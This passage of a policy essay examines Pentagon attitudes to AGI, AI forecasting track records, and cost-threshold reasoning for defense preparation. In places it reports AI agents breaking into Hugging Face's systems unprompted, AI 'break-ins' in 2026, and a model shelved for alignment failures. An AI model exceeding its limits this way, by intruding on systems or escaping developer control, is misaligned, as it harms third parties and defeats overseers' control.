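Air Force leaders talk about AI mainly as a reason to buy aircraft, as one would expect if the services promote threats that justify their equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* describes a speech in which Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, set out his priorities amid growing AI-enabled threats. He wants at least 500 drones that can take over many fighter missions by 2032, plus 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft. His predecessor, Frank Kendall, said in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* that the military fields nothing "until a service wants to buy it."

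The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 fits this explanation too. It included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, which MeriTalk and Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) break down as follows:

| Part of the request | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 1.6% |
| AI and automation | $200 million | 1.5% |
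| Everything else, including ships, underwater craft and supporting software | About $3.6 billion | 27% |

Neither breakdown lists any money for studying AGI. The Pentagon wrote the request before Congress created the steering committee, so it could not have included funds for the committee. Studying a technology is also much cheaper than building aircraft. A hundred analysts at $300,000 a year each would cost $30 million, about a fifth of 1 percent of the total, so a small share would not prove neglect. But because studying AGI is so cheap, no service or contractor has much to gain by campaigning for it.

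A weakness of this explanation is that the weapon could be AGI itself. In the 1950s, supporters of an American nuclear-powered bomber claimed that the Soviets already had one. Someone in the Pentagon could similarly claim that China is close to AGI and ask for billions to build it first, as a congressional commission proposed in 2024. This may not have happened partly because American companies are already building advanced AI with private money. The Pentagon's AI office would be the natural sponsor, but it was in a poor position to campaign for such a program. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering chief, and MeriTalk reported a wave of departures by its senior leaders and technical staff.

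### The danger comes from American companies

Officials may find it harder to see a threat in an American laboratory than in a Chinese one. They reacted strongly to DeepSeek but were indifferent to OpenAI's steeper price cuts, which supports this explanation. MeriTalk reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that "we have a great relationship with our frontier labs" and that the military wanted to harness their commercial dominance. Officials who depend on these labs as suppliers have a reason not to describe their products as a danger to the country.

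However, being American did not protect Anthropic. In iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalls a "holy, holy cow" moment when he read the terms of the military's existing AI contracts. He feared the model might "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the rules. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in July the Air Force told major contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control software by September 1. The Pentagon suspended that order about a month later, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that 17 former officials were still opposing the government's position in October.

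Pentagon leaders can therefore become very alarmed about an American AI company. But Michael was worried that the company would limit what the military could do with its models, which is a different concern from the models becoming too capable for anyone to control.

Alarm may also be weaker because many warnings about AGI come from the companies that sell AI. Friedman observes that defense contractors usually leave detailed warnings to officers and experts, because audiences would discount a warning from someone with something to sell. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on September 12 for slower improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The companies also hold much of the evidence, so the Pentagon can't control what the public learns about AGI the way the White House controlled intelligence about Iraq.

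### AGI threatens roles and command

Officers might avoid a subject that implies machines could do their jobs. Friedman predicts that agencies "will not hype threats that seem to require doctrinal innovation," because new doctrine raises some specialists and demotes others. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with even the AI agents of 2026. In May, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

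But Meink's plans count against this explanation. Fighter pilots have dominated the Air Force's leadership for decades, yet the service is buying hundreds of aircraft to take over some of their missions. The explanation also doesn't clearly predict silence, because an officer who wanted to protect his authority could instead warn constantly about the danger of AGI to argue for keeping people in command.

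### The alarm is about China

If officials have redirected their alarm toward a race with China, they would speak urgently about Chinese AI and treat proposals to slow down as helping Beijing. Stanley did so on September 23, hours before President Xi Jinping was due in the United States. He acknowledged that any new technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." The Hungarian newspaper Népszava, citing Politico, reports that Meink also responded to the calls for a slowdown by describing AI as a race the United States cannot lose.

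Stanley's argument doesn't address every proposal to slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause that would bind both countries, not a unilateral one. And even if Stanley and Meink are right about the race, staying ahead of China would do little by itself to prevent an American system from escaping its developers' control.

Senator Jim Banks's letter to Hegseth has the same focus. He suggests six subjects for the steering committee and asks 18 questions (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). All but one concern China or the rivalry with it. The exception is whether AI could become so good at AI research that its abilities grow very fast, and he immediately follows it by asking whether that could give one side a lasting lead. He also asks how China might sabotage American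 AI and how the United States could detect secret Chinese data centers, but he doesn't ask what the Pentagon should do if an American system acts against orders.

Banks was writing about competition with China, so the letter may not reflect all of his concerns. He took AGI seriously. He noted that many experts expect AI to soon match people at AI research, and he urged the Pentagon to prepare for either rapid or slow progress. His letter shows that a politician can be alarmed about AGI but direct nearly all the alarm at a rival.

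With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan national security legislation, proposed making this focus permanent. In March it asked senators to add China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. The Pentagon would have to identify China's most important AI researchers, data centers and power sources, and assess ways to detect and disrupt Chinese projects. The proposal does cover China's efforts to prevent a loss of control, but it would count a system as AGI either if it performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, or if the defense secretary designates it as AGI because it could substantially change the balance of power with China. Under the second definition, a narrow system for finding submarines might count as AGI.

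The same letter included much of the text of the AGI Preparedness Initiative that Representative Harrigan proposed in June. An advocacy group, not a Pentagon office seeking a larger budget, was therefore promoting the initiative months before he filed his amendment.

Of the five explanations, the race with China has the most direct support in what officials have said. But it explains why they warn about China better than why they don't warn about AGI, since an official could do both by warning that China is about to build AGI. Some warnings about China are also not inflated. In their annual assessment in March, the intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, and there is plenty of evidence for that.

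Another, simpler reason for Stanley's and Meink's statements is that both men work for Trump, who had already rejected limits on AI. The political scientist Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* argues that theories of bureaucratic politics underrate presidents, who choose the people who run the agencies. The two men would probably have said much the same thing whatever the Air Force or the Pentagon's AI office wanted.

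### Officials doubt the claims

If officials show little alarm about AGI because they doubt the case for it on the merits, they should be able to give their reasons, and their views should change as the evidence does. The JASON scientists gave detailed reasons in 2017. Stanley and Meink based their argument on competition with China and did not say that AGI was impossible or far away. Népszava reports that Trump considers the fears baseless because people will keep control of advanced AI. His claim addresses the merits, but he did not support it with any published government analysis.

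Many officials may have doubts about AGI that they never express, since someone who thinks it is nonsense has little reason to give a speech about it. The strongest evidence against widespread doubt is the 2026 survey of national security specialists. Most respondents expected AGI by 2032, but the specialists surveyed may not be typical of officials.

We can't use the theory of threat inflation to determine whether the doubters are right. Kaufmann's first sign of inflation is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts find plausible, and for AGI that range is very wide. In the survey, the middle half of answers on how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years included both 20 percent and 70 percent.

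### What secrecy could hide

A great deal of alarm may be missing from the public record. According to Hindustan Times' summary of a New York Times investigation, the National Security Agency tested Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that officials and AI companies were also working on secret safety measures in August.

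But secrecy better explains why we see no war plans than why we see no threat inflation. An agency that wants more money needs Congress to hear about the danger, so it has a reason to leak. The Air Force's high estimates of Soviet missiles were secret, yet the missile gap became a public controversy. The little that has emerged about classified AI work also doesn't suggest that agencies were well prepared. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish version of the same investigation, reports that the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA had spent billions on AI, but very little of the work anticipated Mythos or the possibility that China might be months from an equivalent.

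### After the summer of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 partly tested these explanations, because American AI systems had done something that security agencies exist to prevent, without help from a foreign enemy. If agencies respond to dangers that fit their missions, the cyber agencies should have reacted most strongly. The NSA treated Mythos as important, but it argued for keeping access to the model. One recently departed official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament," the phrase Stanley later used about slowing AI development. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon was as exposed to runaway AI as any other organization and had avoided its responsibility to assess the risk.

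Even then, officials rarely mentioned AGI. The explanation based on American companies is now weaker, because the government responded to what American models had done. The one based on the race with China still fits well, because Stanley and Meink made their statements after the break-ins.

The government may also be creating an organization that would benefit if people see AI as dangerous. When Trump first suggested an "AI Force" in September, he promised that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows" (Graham 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*). He also said the force would look for bad uses or behavior. The Super Intelligence Force that followed is temporary so far, but if it gains a permanent staff and budget, Friedman's theory predicts that its leaders will emphasize whatever danger justifies them. They might instead protect the industry. The Atomic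 Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because critics thought promotion had weakened its regulation.

The Pentagon's calm about AGI deserves as much skepticism as an AI company's announcement that AGI is close, because the Pentagon's incentives could keep it quiet even if the danger were real. Its calm by itself is therefore not evidence of either sound judgment or bureaucratic failure.

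## Whose claims about AI have held up

We can compare what people predicted about AI with what happened, since the incentives of the Pentagon and the AI companies don't show who is right about AGI. A claim from a skeptic or an enthusiast should count only if it came with a date and an outcome that someone could check by late 2026. Among these claims, forecasters who expected slower progress often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and enthusiasts often predicted broader achievements too early.

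### Skeptics and slower forecasters

Two of the best-known skeptical judgments made no prediction for a specific date. In 2017, JASON's scientists wrote that they saw no signs of a revolution in AGI at the time. In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 AI researchers, and Tech Policy Press reports that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites the same survey as finding that 84 percent thought the neural networks behind today's large models were insufficient for AGI.

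The AAAI respondents may still be right, but the question had no deadline, and "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. If the trial-and-error training behind DeepSeek's R1 led to AGI, people would disagree about whether it was a scaled-up current approach or a new one.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions, made in late 2025, of how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest questions. The paper that introduced the test, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, had found that the best model solved none of them without outside tools. The median expert expected a score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

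A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. The reader added that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them. Even so, the median expert had expected AI to take five years to reach this score.

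Other forecasters came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents seem to have assumed that a hard test would stay hard, instead of extending the trend in scores. The large error on Cybench matters because hacking is the ability that most alarmed officials in 2026.

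### Enthusiasts

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false. It also grades Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. In November 2026, however, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had developed with Claude. McLau was wrong about 2025, but his miss did not show that the idea was absurd.

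In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He seemed to mean all programmers' code, and nothing close to that had happened by September 2025. Anthropic's figures for its own code are much higher but hard to reconcile, and they may measure different things. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In June Anthropic said Claude accounted for over 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits in early 2025. If the June figure is the better one, Anthropic itself probably missed Amodei's target, but he was right that the share would rise very fast.

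*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. Its authors' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. By contrast, OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

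The AI Futures Project's grade depended partly on its scoring choices. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised it from about 65 percent to at least 75. A later update put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, but it also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the improvement may come from removing a bad miss. The group acknowledges that one prediction probably failed, since it has seen no sign that China's government consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The scenario's central claims can't be checked until 2027.

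Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved the other way. Around the start of 2025, their median date for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so the event was still roughly six years away. The question also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which makes it stricter than the Senate bill's definition of AGI. The later date reflects a change in what forecasters believe and cannot show who was right.

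In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. On September 6 it announced that it had succeeded, and defined success as handling well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Its data showed that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Interns need supervision too, so the claim held up, but only by OpenAI's own definition and measurements.

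| Claim | Made | Result by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON: no signs of an AGI revolution | 2017 | No date given | Cannot be scored |
| AAAI survey: scaling is unlikely to yield AGI | 2025 | No date given | Cannot be scored |
| Median expert: 14% on hard coding problems in 2026 | 2025 | At least 33% | Far too low |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | 2024 | Did not happen | Wrong |
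| McLau: 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2025 | By 2025 | Another company's model helped solve one in November 2026 | Too early |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 2025 | Anthropic reported over 80% of its own code for May 2026 | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: pace of progress | 2025 | 65% of predicted pace, later 70–90% | Somewhat too fast |
| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | 2025 | OpenAI says it succeeded | Right, by its own measure |

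### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rate as the tasks get longer. The "50 percent time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, not the model.

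Suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds that a model succeeds. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks (odds of one to one) would then complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks (four to one), and would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less. A ministry that needs very reliable software should therefore pay little attention to the length of task a model completes half the time.

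In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time, because seven months implies growth of about 3.3 times a year and 89 days implies about 17 times.

The measure became unreliable that spring because the test was too easy for the strongest models. In May METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time is longer than the longest tasks in the test. The estimate then depends on the shape of the fitted curve, because there is hardly any data at that length.

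METR published a new version in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about one work week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a work year of 2,000 hours around the middle of 2028. But METR had to estimate how long people would need for some of the new tasks, so the high end of the scale is less certain than the original measurements.

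Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but no computer can quickly check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Much of a general staff's work, such as judging an enemy's intentions, can't be quickly checked by a computer either.

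### Weaker results outside the benchmarks

The research group Active Site tested whether AI helped 153 people with little laboratory experience do the kinds of biology tasks involved in making a virus. In the summer of 2025 it randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025 but provides little evidence about newer ones, for which nobody seems to have published a similar trial.

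Tests on research projects also gave mixed results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, though the failures resemble those on METR's judgment tasks.

Studies of programmers show that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial in 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might take it away. In April 2026 Anthropic's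 staff, who had a newer model, estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast. Even with these differences, the gap is too wide to accept the company's survey at face value.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than METR's tests. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes far shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. His argument is strong because the figures come from companies that have an interest in looking impressive. But employees choose which tasks to give an AI, and they may give better models harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

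AI's effect on AI research matters most for forecasts of AGI, and the evidence on it changed late in the year. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research speed. METR staff were then partway through an investigation inside the company. The newsletter thezvi quotes their conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). They found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

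The two findings are compatible. If the pace of research doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, the pace without AI would have been almost 1.5 times what it was before, so AI would have made research about a third faster. If AI caused all of the increase, it would have doubled the speed. Both speedups are larger than some forecasters had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

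### What AI companies gain and lose by raising the alarm

Lindsay complains that AI companies profit from excitement about AGI, but they can profit from alarm too. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings of catastrophe make the companies' products look powerful and feed the idea of a race against China. Tech Policy Press points to a bias unrelated to profit, which is that people who doubt AGI seldom choose careers building it. A company's engineers can therefore sincerely agree with one another and still be wrong.

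An alarming finding about AI can also promote the company it concerns. METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out the same month the company first sold shares to the public. METR had its own reasons to publish, but an investor could read the report as good news.

A company's action is evidence that it believes its own claims if it would have been unlikely to take that action otherwise. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence of this kind. thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI pulled the model because of alignment failures, in the same week that Google announced a competitor, Gemini 4 Argon. A company that thought its model was safe would have had a strong reason to release it. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks in August. Pausing is expensive because it delays the next product while the company keeps paying for its data centers.

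But OpenAI lost less by shelving the model than first appeared. It sold a cheaper model instead, GPT-6.1 Sol, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The decision to shelve the model was good evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling that model but weak evidence that AGI was near. A model can exceed its instructions because it is very capable, unreliable, or both.

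Other acts of caution required even less sacrifice. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. The decision attracted wide publicity, and OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but a company that only wanted attention could have done the same thing.

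A company's disclosure of a failure is most informative when nobody else was about to reveal it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already reported the July 2026 attack on its systems when OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. OpenAI still deserves some credit for identifying its agents as the source, but it could not have kept the attack itself secret. Calls for the whole industry to slow down also need careful interpretation, because a leading company may benefit if its rivals have to slow down too. A company gives stronger evidence when it accepts a disadvantage that its rivals don't share.

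### Ranking evidence by independence

An official can't ignore the AI companies, which know more about their models than anyone else, but should give more weight to evidence the companies don't control.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own figures | Anthropic's staff survey | The company chooses what to measure and publish |
| Outside investigation with the company's permission | METR's work inside Anthropic | The company can withhold evidence |
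| Outside test | ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath | Tests cover a narrow set of tasks |
| Result that anyone can check | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | One success does not give a success rate |
| Unplanned incident | Attack on Hugging Face | Nobody controlled the conditions |

METR's investigation at Anthropic was more independent than a company report but less so than an ordinary audit. Anthropic could remove nonpublic information, and it removed much of the evidence METR found most revealing. In its summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, so it did not have to endorse Anthropic's view.

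Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an outside test made up of unfamiliar puzzles, with special supporting software and 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. The lower score is the fairer one to compare with other companies' models. OpenAI's president said the model might one day count as the first AGI, but the organization that runs the test said that solving its puzzles would not prove that a model is AGI.

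Testers can also check whether a company has trained its model on the answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in a very hard mathematics test, and Epoch kept the other 20 secret. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 50 percent of the secret ones, the opposite of the pattern memorization would have produced.

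The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows why an independent check matters more than a disinterested source. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced the proof in the week of the company's stock market debut. But he wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two outside organizations certified the 17 million lines of code within a day, using several independent checkers. Anthropic's interest in the result could not make a false proof pass. However, the check does not show how many other problems Claude failed to solve or how much Alpöge contributed.

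Unplanned incidents are the hardest evidence for a company to stage or select. OpenAI had no commercial reason to want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. The attack proved that existing models could break into a real company without being told to, but it doesn't show how often they would do so, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar agents stayed within their limits.

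## What evidence should move a defense institution

Even with good evidence, an official can only estimate the probability that AGI is near, and a ministry can't decide what to buy from that probability alone. Evidence that justifies a cheap precaution may be far too weak to justify reorganizing an army.

### The action threshold

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have studied the same problem in counterterrorism. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they judge a security measure by four quantities: the likelihood of a successful attack, the harm it would do, how much the measure reduces that risk, and what the measure costs. An article in Slate illustrates the method with a crash barrier on a dangerous curve in a road. An analyst multiplies the chance of an accident by its cost and by the share of that cost the barrier would prevent. The barrier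 is worth building if the result exceeds its price.

Suppose a country that had done nothing to prepare for AGI would suffer a loss *L* if AGI arrived. A measure that costs *C* and averts a share *e* of that loss has an expected benefit of *p* × *e* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that AGI arrives. The measure is worth taking when *p* exceeds its action threshold, *C*/(*eL*).

The figures below are invented. They assume a loss of $1,000 billion, roughly what the United States spends on defense in a year.

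| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge, such as contingency plans, expert staff and backup communications | $10 billion | 20% | 10 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 5% |
| Reorganizing the armed forces around AGI | $300 billion | 50% | 300 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 60% |

Three officials who put the probability at 10, 30 and 50 percent could disagree about dates, but all of them should buy the hedge and refuse the reorganization. Only someone below 5 percent, like Lindsay, or above 60 percent has reason to choose differently. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn polarized arguments into work on concrete strategies. Danzig doubts the concept of AGI but still supports concrete steps. He told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon needs more AI experts at senior levels, officers with a working knowledge of the technology,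 and closer relationships with AI companies. He thinks building these now is the best preparation for an unpredictable future.

Buying the hedge also weakens the case for the reorganization, and a planner who compares each measure with doing nothing will miss this. If the hedge averts 20 percent of the loss and the reorganization would raise the total to 50 percent, the reorganization adds only 30 percentage points, or $300 billion. It would then break even only if AGI were certain.

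### Lead time

An official who sees a 5 percent chance of AGI arriving each year has more reason to hurry with preparations that take longer. If a contingency plan takes a year to write, the chance that AGI arrives before it is ready is 5 percent. For new power grid control systems that take seven years to install, the chance is about 30 percent (1 − 0.95⁷).

A ministry can safely wait for a clear sign of AGI only if it could finish preparing between the sign and the time AGI arrives. If the sign came two years ahead, the ministry could write the plan in time, but it would finish the control systems five years late. It therefore has to decide on slow measures with weaker evidence. The specialists in the 2026 IST survey split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come.

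A measure that takes longer to prepare is also less valuable, because it averts little or nothing if AGI arrives first. The *p* in the formula should be the chance that AGI arrives after the measure is ready and while it is still useful. If an official sees a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years, and 3 of those 10 percentage points fall before the measure would be ready, *p* is 7 percent.

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Danzig wants the Pentagon to prepare faster because he expects its long-range predictions to fail. He argues that dates are harder to predict than events, citing the historian Niall Ferguson's finding that bond prices barely fell in the weeks after Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination in 1914, although people had discussed a great European war for decades.

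Danzig's main example of slowness is the Pentagon's purchase of heavily protected trucks called MRAPs. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq between summer 2005 and spring 2008. All the main types of bomb had appeared by 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for the trucks, partly because the services hoped wars like the one in Iraq would be short. A defender of the delay argued that nobody could have foreseen the need in 2003. Danzig agrees, and concludes that the Pentagon needs a second, much faster way to buy equipment in an emergency.

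Danzig would also have officials postpone some decisions. A weapon's designers could leave the choice of software until late in development, when they know more about what is available. For AI, this might mean building a secure data center now and choosing the models when it opens. He also favors factories that can switch products quickly. He describes a DARPA program that could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks, so nobody had to predict which virus would appear.

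### Updating on evidence

To use a threshold, an official also has to know how far new evidence should move the probability. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the current odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A ratio of 10 changes them to 10 to 9, or about 53 percent.

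An official who starts at 2 percent should refuse the hedge. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises his estimate to almost 6 percent, and he should then buy the hedge. An official who starts at 10 percent would need evidence with a ratio of 13.5 to reach the 60 percent threshold for the reorganization.

Evidence is stronger when little else could have produced it. At Daventry in 1935, the trace would hardly have moved on each pass if the bomber had not reflected radio waves, so the movement was very strong evidence that it did. An AI company's announcement that AGI is near is almost no evidence if the company would have made it even with AGI far away. Disappointing results should lower the estimate. If a model fails a test, and failure was three times as likely with AGI far away as with AGI near, a 10 percent estimate that AGI is near should fall to just under 4 percent.

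Officials can easily count similar demonstrations twice. Suppose five companies announce within a few months that their models have passed the same difficult test, and each announcement alone would have a ratio of 3. Multiplying the five ratios gives 243, which would raise an official's estimate of the probability that AGI is near from 10 percent to 96 percent. But if the companies train their models in similar ways, the first success made the other four likely whether or not AGI is near. The official should therefore use a ratio for each later success that takes the first into account. If that ratio is 1.1, the five together justify an estimate of only about 33 percent.

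In 1955, American observers in Moscow apparently counted the same Soviet bombers more than once. Skeptics make the same mistake when they treat several old AI failures with one cause as separate evidence that AI doesn't work.

### Judging the people who warn

Officials often have to respond to a warning before anyone can test it. In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy proposed a way to do this. Clarke was a White House counterterrorism chief who was alarmed about al-Qaeda before September 11. He and Eddy studied experts whose accurate warnings went unheeded, including Ivor van Heerden, who modeled storm surges and concluded before Hurricane Katrina that New Orleans's levees were far too weak.

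Clarke describes the resulting "Cassandra Coefficient" in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. It covers the person giving the warning, the issue, the people who would have to act, and the critics. He and Eddy applied it to several possible disasters, including ones involving AI. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke thinks a warning deserves attention if it comes from a recognized expert who relies on data and has asked other experts to prove him wrong.

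The weakness of this method is that Clarke and Eddy's past cases were people who had been right, so the cases can't show how many careful experts were wrong. Danzig makes a similar complaint about people who admire Winston Churchill's warnings about Germany but forget how badly he misjudged the Gallipoli campaign and Gandhi. A reader of the Gazette noted that anyone who predicted a slump in every major city would be right about a few. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with choosing warnings well but doubts that they explained how.

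Such traits may be only weak evidence that a warning will come true. Suppose 90 percent of experts whose warnings come true invite others to disprove them, as do 60 percent of experts whose warnings prove false. The invitation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so an official who gave a warning a 10 percent chance of coming true should raise that to about 14 percent.

An expert with data and a good record can be right about a danger and still be far off about its speed. Clarke's own warning about sea level is an example. He told the MIT audience that the sea could rise 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075, which is close to a forecast he credits to the climate scientist James Hansen, who had been right about global warming in the 1980s. But the sea is rising by about half a centimeter a year, so the 2050 date is almost certainly wrong.

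Clarke is more convincing about why officials ignore good warnings. They find it hard to believe in something that has never happened, and often no single person is responsible for acting. Both problems apply to AGI. He and Eddy want a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no agency is handling. Such an office could also keep a record of the warnings it dismissed, so later officials would know how often warnings of each kind had come true.

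### Objections to acting on thresholds

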